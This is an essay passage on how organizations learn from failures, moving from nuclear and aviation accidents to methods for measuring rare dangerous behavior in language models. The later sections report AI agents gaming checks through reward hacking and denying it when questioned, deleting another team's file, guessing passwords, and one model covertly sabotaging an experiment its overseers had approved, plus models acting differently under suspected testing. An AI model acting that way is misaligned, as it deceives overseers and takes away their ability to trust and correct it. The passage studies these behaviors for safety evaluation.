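At a coal mine, the change could be more attention from inspectors. In later work on railroads, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum identify four ways companies can learn from failures: analyzing their own accidents, copying what others did after theirs, adopting recommendations from outside investigators, and following new regulations that result from such investigations. New rules can make a whole industry safer even if hardly anyone at the companies understands the reasons for them. In accident statistics, this may look the same as companies studying one another's failures.

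The statistics also depend on what people report, like pilots' counts of near collisions. In 1984, US regulators introduced a computerized surveillance system that substantially increased the number of reported airline incidents. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore analyzed accidents separately, because they are hard to hide, and still found that varied causes were associated with improvement.

Some companies disappear from the data. Suppose five airlines have four accidents per 100,000 flights and five others have one, for an average of 2.5. If two of the dangerous airlines go bankrupt and the survivors' own rates stay the same, the average drops to 2.1. The industry has become safer even though none of the companies has learned anything.

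People can also improve their record by avoiding difficult work. *Learning from success and failure among skilled workers* (2016) studies doctors in Florida who put stents into blocked heart arteries. It proposes that doctors attempt harder cases after successes and easier ones after failures. If so, a doctor's results could improve after a failure with no gain in skill. Patients might benefit if the hard cases went to a more skilled doctor, but the first doctor would still not know what had gone wrong.

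### What the evidence implies for a lone operator

Every company in these studies could find out something about its peers. The research can therefore show whether companies improve after other people's failures, but not how a company would fare if it never heard about them.

Even when companies in these industries learn from their own failures, they have outside help. When an American airline has an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency, investigates the cause. Its investigators have seen many accidents at other airlines and know what to look for. Haunschild and Sullivan took the causes in their data from the agency's reports. An airline that learns from its own crash this way also learns from other airlines' crashes. A lone operator that had the same crash without such investigators would probably learn less.

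An isolated organization may also have no failures of its own to learn from, or too little experience to benefit from it. In about a third of the yearly records that Haunschild and Sullivan collected, the airline had gone three years without an accident or incident, so they could not measure how varied the causes were. Kim et al. found that, among US banks founded between 1984 and 1998, successes and recoveries from trouble improved the chance of survival only after a bank had accumulated a certain amount of such experience.

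An isolated organization can still learn. Specialist airlines improved after varied events of their own, with no clear sign that industry experience helped them. A lone operator can also read published investigations of other people's accidents, and the studies give no reason to think it has to join a formal exchange to benefit from them. The results from banks and hospitals suggest that nearby failures are especially useful, though neither set of results shows whether this is because people nearby share more information or because their problems are more alike.

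The larger gap in the evidence concerns rare failures. Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest US airlines each averaged three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, so they had plenty of failures to study. But fatal accidents happened only about once in three million flights. Haunschild and Sullivan had 15 years of records from 310 airlines, and fatal accidents were still so rare that they analyzed them together with the other failures.

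## What has happened when one operator's warning did not reach the others?

Unlike the companies in these studies, nuclear operators in the 1970s and 1980s often could not find out anything about their peers' accidents. Two of the industry's worst accidents followed earlier events at plants with similar reactors, and engineers elsewhere had already worked out much of what was wrong.

### A stuck valve in Ohio

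The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania both had reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). In this design, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, controls the pressure, and a relief valve at its top opens if the pressure gets too high. The control rooms had no gauge showing how much water was around the fuel, so operators judged the amount by the water level in the pressurizer.

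If the relief valve sticks open, that level becomes misleading. The pressure drops, the water around the fuel starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then shows the system filling up even though the reactor is losing water. Operators had also learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a sudden rise in pressure could break pipes. A crew that trusted both the gauge and its training would therefore turn off the emergency pumps when the reactor needed them.

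On September 24, 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977). The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The pressurizer filled up, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps. About 25 minutes later, they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed a backup valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was unharmed.

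### Where the memos stopped

Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had looked into the event, wrote to seven colleagues on November 1, 1977, proposing that the company tell its customers when they could safely turn off the emergency pumps. The only reply came from Frank Walters, who worked for one of the seven. Walters thought the operators had responded correctly, given their training, and worried that following Kelly's rule would fill the system completely.

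In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the case more forcefully. He warned that if the reactor had been at full power, the water might well have dropped below the top of the fuel, damaging it. He proposed that operators leave the pumps on until the water was safely below its boiling point. The revised proposal went to the department that dealt with customers, where people again worried about overfilling. In August its manager, Donald Hallman, asked another section to settle the question. By the following March nobody had done so, and B&W's customers had received no new instructions.

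Other people had found the same hazard. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large power producer, calculated that a small leak could make the pressurizer level misleading. B&W and the NRC received the analysis. In January 1978 an NRC official also warned colleagues that operators might make this mistake, but the agency did not alert the plants. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that B&W and the NRC had disregarded several such warnings.

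Kelly and Dunn could explain the failure at Davis-Besse from a single event because engineers understand how water and steam behave. Five months after the failure, people had recognized and explained it, but the explanation had not reached the operators who would need it next.

Three Mile Island also had a near miss in March 1978, when its relief valve opened when it should not have. The plant then installed a light in the control room to help operators check the valve. But the light showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, and the valve could stay open even after the signal was sent.

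At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. The relief valve opened and stuck, but the light went out as if the valve had closed. The operators saw the pressurizer level rising and, within about five minutes, turned off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until a newly arrived supervisor had someone close the backup valve. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half the fuel eventually melted.

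### Would the rule have prevented the accident?

The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps on early in the accident. Following Dunn's rule would have meant leaving them on. Within about two weeks of the accident, the NRC had instructed plants with B&W reactors not to turn off the pumps based on the pressurizer level alone, so sending such a warning was clearly feasible.

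We can only infer whether the crew would have followed the rule. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* was written by Derivan, the shift supervisor who faced the same situation at Davis-Besse in 1977. If the operators did what they were trained to do, a letter from B&W would have had to overcome that training while more than 100 alarms were going off. The crew would have been more likely to follow a rule they had practiced on a simulator.

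Still, the rule would probably have prevented most of the damage. The operators only had to change one decision, and they had more than an hour to reconsider it. The Davis-Besse crew had worked out the problem without any warning, though their reactor was at much lower power and a few minutes' delay would have mattered less.

The lawsuits after the accident did not settle who was responsible. Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that the utility sought four billion dollars from the NRC, alleging that the agency had caused the loss by failing to pass on what had happened at Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the claim, and a federal appeals court dismissed the resulting lawsuit in 1984, ruling that the law shields this kind of regulatory decision. The plant's owners also sued B&W, but the two sides settled during the trial.

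### An accident at Leningrad

The RBMK was a large Soviet power reactor. Under some conditions, its chain reaction sped up when more of its cooling water turned to steam, so a rise in power could cause a further rise. The first RBMK stood near Leningrad. In *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct the accident there on the night of November 30, 1975.

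An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the fuel, a gas that absorbs neutrons and makes the reactor hard to restart. The crew tried to restart it anyway by pulling out nearly all the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. Only one part of the core responded, and power there rose too fast. A fuel channel burst, and workers later had to remove nearly 100 leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

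Much of this account comes from memoirs, and the people who were there disagree about what it means. Abakumov, an engineer on the shift, blames Karrask, the operator at the controls, for raising the power too quickly. Karrask complained that he was reprimanded when, in his view, the crew deserved awards for saving the country from a disaster. The findings of the official investigation are still unpublished.

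The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. According to Yusov and colleagues, energy ministry staff who were preparing to start their own RBMKs could not take part in the investigation or read its files. Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad when the accident happened. He tried to read the control room log the next day, but the director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the energy ministry.

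The fullest official account is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their earlier findings and published a 1991 report by a Soviet commission. The commission wrote that experts who reviewed the RBMK in 1976 understood that its design had caused the Leningrad accident of November 30, 1975, and called for a faster shutdown system. The official explanation, however, was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The advisers concluded that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. The Soviet government had approved the design of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors on December 1, 1975, the day after that accident.

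One lesson from Leningrad did reach Chernobyl, but without the reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test during which Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that a new rule after the 1975 accident required operators to shut down the reactor if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. He said people at Chernobyl thought the rule was there to help them keep the power evenly spread. Dyatlov had an interest in saying so, since a Soviet court had sent him to prison for the accident, but the advisers and the commission also found that operators did not know how important the rule was for safety. A newcomer to the imaginary group would likewise inherit its ban on government websites without knowing the reason for it.

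### A warning that did arrive

The rule mattered because the control rods had a flaw. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed out that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up.

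The emergency shutdown strongly reduced the reaction when the core held the equivalent of about 30 rods, but according to calculations the commission cited, it increased the reaction for the first eight seconds when the core held the equivalent of only seven.

Engineers discovered the flaw in the RBMK control rods in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief designer then told all the RBMK plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit never came into force, and he did not fix the rods. Since the plants had been informed, secrecy does not explain why the flaw remained. The IAEA's advisers report a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

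On April 26, 1986, the crew at Chernobyl was testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it coasted to a stop. The reactor was at about 200 megawatts, well below the 700 the plan called for, and nearly all the control rods were out. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisers think the rods probably made a decisive contribution, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

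Yusov and colleagues believe that Chernobyl might not have happened if people had drawn the right conclusions from the Leningrad accident and shared them openly. This is plausible but uncertain. If the Chernobyl crew had known that taking out too many rods could disable the emergency shutdown, they would have had a strong reason to stop the test. But the Leningrad accident did not reveal the flaw in the rods, and operators at other plants would have learned little about the design from a report that blamed Karrask. The Chernobyl crew also broke the 15-rod rule they already had.

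A redesign would have been more reliable than a warning because it would not have depended on the crew. The commission wrote that carrying out the changes proposed after the 1983 tests might have prevented the accident. The advisers pointed out that even with those changes, other weaknesses, such as a failed pump or a burst fuel channel, could have set off an almost identical accident.

Other countries at first learned the wrong lesson from Chernobyl. In August 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that an unlikely series of violations by the operators had caused the accident, and they did not disclose the flaw in the control rods. The agency's advisers found this explanation plausible and based their first report on it. But the Soviet experts had also shared data, which allowed outsiders to find the mistake. Some analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from the data and began to look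 for a missing mechanism. Western researchers suggested the rods, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

### Institutions for passing on warnings

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found a serious lack of communication about safety within and among the companies that built and ran the plant. In December 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to fix this. Plants report problems to INPO, whose analysts pick out the important ones, look for similar events elsewhere, and write up the causes with recommendations for every plant. INPO's inspection teams then check whether plants have carried out the recommendations. Members have a strong incentive to cooperate because a serious accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry.

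Most reports never lead to a major warning. INPO numbers its most important reports by year, and one it issued in November 2002 was only the fourth that year. These reports are for members, so an operator outside the system would not receive them.

The NRC collects reports too, and in 1979 it began a program to search them for *accident precursors*, events that could have been the first part of a serious accident. Analysts put each event into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

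The first study covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, fewer than one in 100. By combining them, the analysts estimated that American reactors had suffered core damage about once every 200 to 600 reactor-years. Nobody could have made this estimate from one plant's record. But it depends heavily on the model of what might have happened after each precursor, and INPO's reviewers thought the rate was much too high.

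American aviation built its system after a similar failure to pass on a warning. In late 1974 the crew of a United Airlines plane approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such problems, but many did not trust an agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

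Analysts, many of them former pilots and air traffic controllers, read each report. Because the reports are confidential rather than anonymous, the analysts can call the sender to ask what happened. They then remove names and other identifying details. If a danger looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also publish a monthly bulletin and put some reports in a public database, which even a lone operator can read. The system has received more than two million reports, and in recent years it has received about 100,000 annually.

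### What the reports leave out

A confidential reporting system cannot measure how often pilots make a given mistake, because nobody counts the flights on which they could have made it or the mistakes they did not report. If only one in ten pilots who fly at the wrong altitude reports it, and new equipment then makes controllers more likely to notice, perhaps one in two will report it to avoid a penalty. Reports will rise fivefold even if pilots make no more mistakes than before. NASA warns users that the database of reports can show only the minimum number of times a problem happened.

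Analysts also have no uneventful flights to compare with the reported ones, so they can easily miss a cause, as the engineers did when they looked only at shuttle flights with damaged joints. Reports are better for revealing a new hazard or describing how one mistake led to another.

Even a careful record may omit the important part. The NRC's record of the 1977 event lists five steps, from the false signal to the closing of the backup valve. It does not mention that the operators had turned off the emergency pumps, which is what the crew at Three Mile Island most needed to know. A reader would reasonably conclude that the problem was a faulty valve.

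People can also receive a warning and fail to act on it, or fix only part of the problem. On June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse lost all water supply to its steam generators. An operator's mistake and equipment failures disabled both backup pumps, and the steam generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2005). Cooling water again escaped through the relief valve, but this time the operators closed the backup valve and restored the water supply before the fuel was damaged.

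Afterward the NRC checked whether other plants had an engineer close at hand to advise the operators in an emergency, which was one of the lessons of Three Mile Island. Most had one in the control room or immediately available, but the agency found three plants where the arrangement was deficient.

Davis-Besse's most serious failure to use shared information came later. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in its reactor's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. The NRC's precursor analysts later estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about six in 1,000.

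The industry had known about both parts of this hazard for years. In 1988 the NRC had warned plants that leaking boric acid could corrode steel, and in 1991 a French plant had found a leak in a similar nozzle. In 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at Oconee, a South Carolina plant that also had B&W reactors. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year, but agreed to let Davis-Besse wait until February.

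The plant also had its own warning signs. Rust and boric acid had been clogging air filters in the reactor building so quickly that staff sometimes had to change them every other day instead of once a month. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on earlier experience at other plants.

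## How well can one operator measure a model's rare dangerous behaviors?

An operator that holds a language model's weights can copy the model onto more chips, give every copy the same job, and keep going until a rare failure appears. This is close to the impossible experiment of putting the Davis-Besse reactor through the same accident ten thousand times to find out how often its crew would turn off the pumps. The ability to do this is a serious objection to the claim that a lone operator sees too few failures, because most of the operator's exposure no longer has to come from real use.

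The objection is partly right. Since 2025, researchers have published several methods for estimating how often a model will do something too rare to turn up in an ordinary test, and an operator can use most of them alone. But the operator usually has to know which behavior to look for, and can learn how often it occurs without learning why.

### From common failures to rare ones

Some misbehavior is common enough to find without a special method. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, often engage in *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a task's automatic checks while violating its purpose. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behavior. For the tracker, researchers run each model through 25 scenarios and average the share of runs in which the agent cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of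 runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

An operator could discover most of these problems in an afternoon, though measuring precise rates takes longer. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and its estimate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found comparable rates in its own cybersecurity tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers questioned the models afterward, they often did not admit to cheating,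 so reading the transcript is more reliable than asking the model.

Other failures rarely show on a first try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests and used another AI model as a *judge* to decide whether each answer was harmful. The judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer harmful for five of the requests (1.6%). The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

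A few mistakes by the judge could produce much of this effect. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers, even if the model never misbehaved. The result for Olmo suggests the judge made fewer false alarms than that. If its false alarm rate was about the same for both models, false alarms could explain at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

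Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests produces more than three million answers per model. That is practical for short answers from a small model, but not for long tasks run on a large one. Measuring *tail risk*, the part of total risk that comes from the rarest and worst behaviors, therefore requires a more efficient method than repeated sampling.

### Forecasting from near failures

One solution is to measure how close the model came to failing on each test query and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a random answer to it will show the behavior. If two queries have produced only refusals, but one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion, the operator can ignore the second for longer.

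Measuring such small probabilities by sampling would be slow. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a harmful output and multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to the output's tokens. This takes one pass through the model and works even if the model would almost never write the output. But it measures only one wording of the harmful answer, and a model may have many ways to say the same thing.

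The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities are spaced. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the scores have a simple tail:

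ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are constants. The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends it to queries rarer than any in the test.

Suppose an operator tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million, and about one query in 100 is at least that risky. The highest is one in 10,000, and about one query in 1,000 is that risky. If the other eight fall on the same line, the forecast looks like this:

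| Share of queries at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Each row adds the same amount to the score, which reduces the number of zeros in the probability by a third, from six to four, then to about 2.7 and about 1.8. The worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behavior about once in 60 tries, although no query in the test would produce it more than once in 10,000 tries. If users sent 100,000 such queries once each, the chance of at least one failure would be somewhat over 10%.

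Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are coarse, but much more informative than knowing only that 900 queries produced no failures.

The errors can be very large. In a wider set of forecasts of the single worst query's risk, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

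Forecasts tend to be too low if real use contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million and makes a model likely to grant a request it should refuse. Ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100 of these, but a test with a million prompts would probably contain none, and its ten highest scores would then come only from ordinary prompts. They also tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

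Fitting the line better will not help if a model's behavior on ordinary prompts carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small group for fitting the line and a large group for checking it, and they adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. They apply an adjustment to a task only when it would lower that task's risk score, which makes the model less likely to become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

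In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training aimed only at safety. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14. The idea is promising, but the training targets one risk at a time, so a model whose password leaks have become easy to forecast may have other failures that are as unpredictable as before.

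### Making the failure more common on purpose

*Importance sampling* is a way to observe many failures without waiting for them. The operator alters the model so that it fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues record the model's internal activity while it processes safe and unsafe examples, and calculate the average difference. Adding that difference back while the model writes makes harmful answers much more likely. For one request, they then estimate the original model's chance of a harmful answer as

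(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are k answers from the altered model, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model would. The judge sets h(xᵢ) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it once in five. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. An operator that draws 100 answers from the altered model should find about 20 harmful ones, so its estimate is 20 × 0.0005 / 100, or one in 10,000. Finding 20 harmful answers with the original model would take about 200,000 tries.

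The savings are smaller in practice. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does. Suppose the original model gives another harmful answer three times in 10,000, while the altered model gives it only once in 10,000. About 99 times out of 100, the operator's 100 answers will not include it, and the estimate will stay near one in 10,000 when the true rate is four in 10,000. If they do include it, it will count as three whole failures and push the estimate up to 3%, which is 75 times too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the altered model close to the original, such as by blending the two models' probabilities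 for each token.

Long transcripts make the correction less stable, because the operator multiplies together the ratios of the two models' probabilities for every token. If the probabilities differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the combined ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and an agent's job can easily run longer than that.

Building the altered model also requires examples of the behavior, which are scarce when a failure happens once in 100 million runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by retraining the model toward the failure with a substitute signal that gives partial credit for getting closer. They estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling,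 even with training included. But they could independently check the true probabilities of these events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and the larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion weights. Estimating how often a frontier agent attempts a break-in is much harder.

Both kinds of importance sampling require access to the model's weights. A covert operator with a stolen copy can alter the model's internal activity, which most legitimate customers can't do because they rent the model through its developer's servers.

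### Approaching the failure in steps

*Sequential simulation* needs only the model's answers. It breaks one very rare event into several more common ones, each more severe than the last, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given Fₘ₋₁)

Suppose an operator wants to know how often prompts of a certain kind produce answers longer than 10,000 tokens. It tries 50, and five produce answers longer than 1,000 tokens, so it estimates that about 10% of prompts do. It then makes small random changes to those five prompts, rejecting any change that brings the answer under 1,000 tokens, until it has a new set of 50. Five of these produce answers longer than 4,000 tokens. The operator builds a third set from those five in the same way, and ten of the 50 produce answers longer than 10,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500, after about 150 tries. With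 150 unrelated prompts, the operator would have had a 74% chance of seeing no answer that long.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study excessively long answers from ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 evaluations.

Length works well as a measure because an answer can be partway to being too long. It is less clear what would count as partway to guessing a password. The imaginary group could invent a scale, perhaps starting with repeated attempts to load the page and moving on to a search for the login form. But that scale would miss any cases where the model goes straight from the error page to guessing a password.

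The prompts are also artificial. Eshra and colleagues generate them with a mathematical procedure so that everyone can test different models on exactly the same mix. They caution that the results are meant for controlled comparison and do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use.

### Rehearsing a release

Deployment simulation, by contrast, uses realistic inputs but does not make rare failures more common. Williams and colleagues had new models continue real conversations people had with older ones, and analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. They put the detection limit for new kinds of misbehavior at about three in 100,000. The password attempts, at one in 300,000, would be about nine times too rare to detect.

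Above that limit, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was not clearly more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Many rates had changed little, and the simulation did better on those that had changed more.

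Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently than they would in real use. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment. A lone operator can reuse its own scaffolding in a simulation, which should help, but it can't perfectly copy the websites its model visits.

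Unlike the other methods, deployment simulation includes an automated audit that searches the simulated conversations for misbehavior nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues show that this audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is an advantage for a lone operator, provided the new behavior is frequent enough to occur in the simulation and unusual enough for the audit to detect.

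The operator also needs a supply of realistic conversations. A large developer can use its customers' conversations, with the necessary permissions. The imaginary group has only its own 300,000 runs and whatever is public. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still informative forecasts. WildChat would be less useful to a group whose model mostly collects figures from websites.

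### What every estimate depends on

An operator must decide what to count before it can measure a rate. The group could estimate how often its model guesses passwords because it has seen the model do so once. Before that, it might have accurately estimated the rates of insults, fraud and dangerous chemistry without thinking to test for password guessing. Other people's incident reports help even if they contain no statistics, because an operator can learn what to test for from a single sentence about an unfamiliar kind of failure.

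The judge then has to recognize the behavior reliably, and rarer behaviors require a lower false alarm rate. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. A million runs will produce about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. The raw count overstates the failure rate about a hundredfold, and someone has to read about a thousand flagged transcripts to correct it. If the judge also misses some real failures, reading the flagged transcripts will not reveal them.

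Published estimates of cheating vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis audited each of 1,518 attempts by 22 models. When models had not been told not to cheat, 37.1% of their successful attempts involved cheating. The figures are not directly comparable because the audits counted different things and covered different models, but an operator that relied on the lowest would have considered cheating a minor problem.

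Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni therefore plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect when a model takes them. This gives dependable counts of the planted cheats, but a model that cheats in some other way can still escape notice.

Finally, the test inputs have to resemble real ones, because small differences can greatly change how often a behavior occurs. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that worked in networks of 256 and could see their neighbors' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An operator that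 tested its agents one at a time and then put them to work in teams could underestimate cheating by a factor of 20, even if its statistics were correct.

### When the model suspects a test

Even a test that closely copies real use may give misleading results, because models sometimes act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Researchers call this suspicion *evaluation awareness* and usually measure it by checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test.

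In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models 20 times each through a research project at a fictional AI company, where the project's leaders had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, for example by replacing a file with zeros so that the experiment appeared to run normally but had no effect. Only one other model did anything covert, in a single run.

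In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion did not obviously make it behave better or worse. With so few runs, a substantial effect in either direction could easily go undetected. Lynch and colleagues also can't rule out that the sabotage and the stated suspicion both came from recognizing the scenario as a test. If so, the test might overstate the danger, because a model could treat the project as a story and play a part in it.

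Ten models showed no covert sabotage, but that result is hard to interpret. Twenty clean runs of a model are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Lynch and colleagues had also refined the scenario mainly against two models, one of them Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a slightly different scenario might have led the others to covert sabotage.

The error that evaluation awareness causes in an estimate depends on when the model suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of test runs, at random, and always behaves well when it does. The measured rate will be 40% of the true one, which is a small error compared with those of the forecasting methods. The error would be much larger if the model became suspicious mainly when it had a chance to misbehave, for example because an unguarded password looked like bait. The operator could then run the test millions of times and never see the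 failure.

Williams and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that models continuing real conversations voiced suspicion of being tested about as often as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. This finding covers only suspicion that the models expressed, and it comes mainly from chats, where a tester has less to fake than in a job that involves a browser, a website and a password.

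### Knowing how often without knowing why

The same rate of dangerous behavior can result from different problems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model intends to deceive. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to notice the harm in a request needs different safeguards from one that notices and proceeds. To tell these cases apart, they read the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behavior, and vary the scenario to see how the behavior changes.

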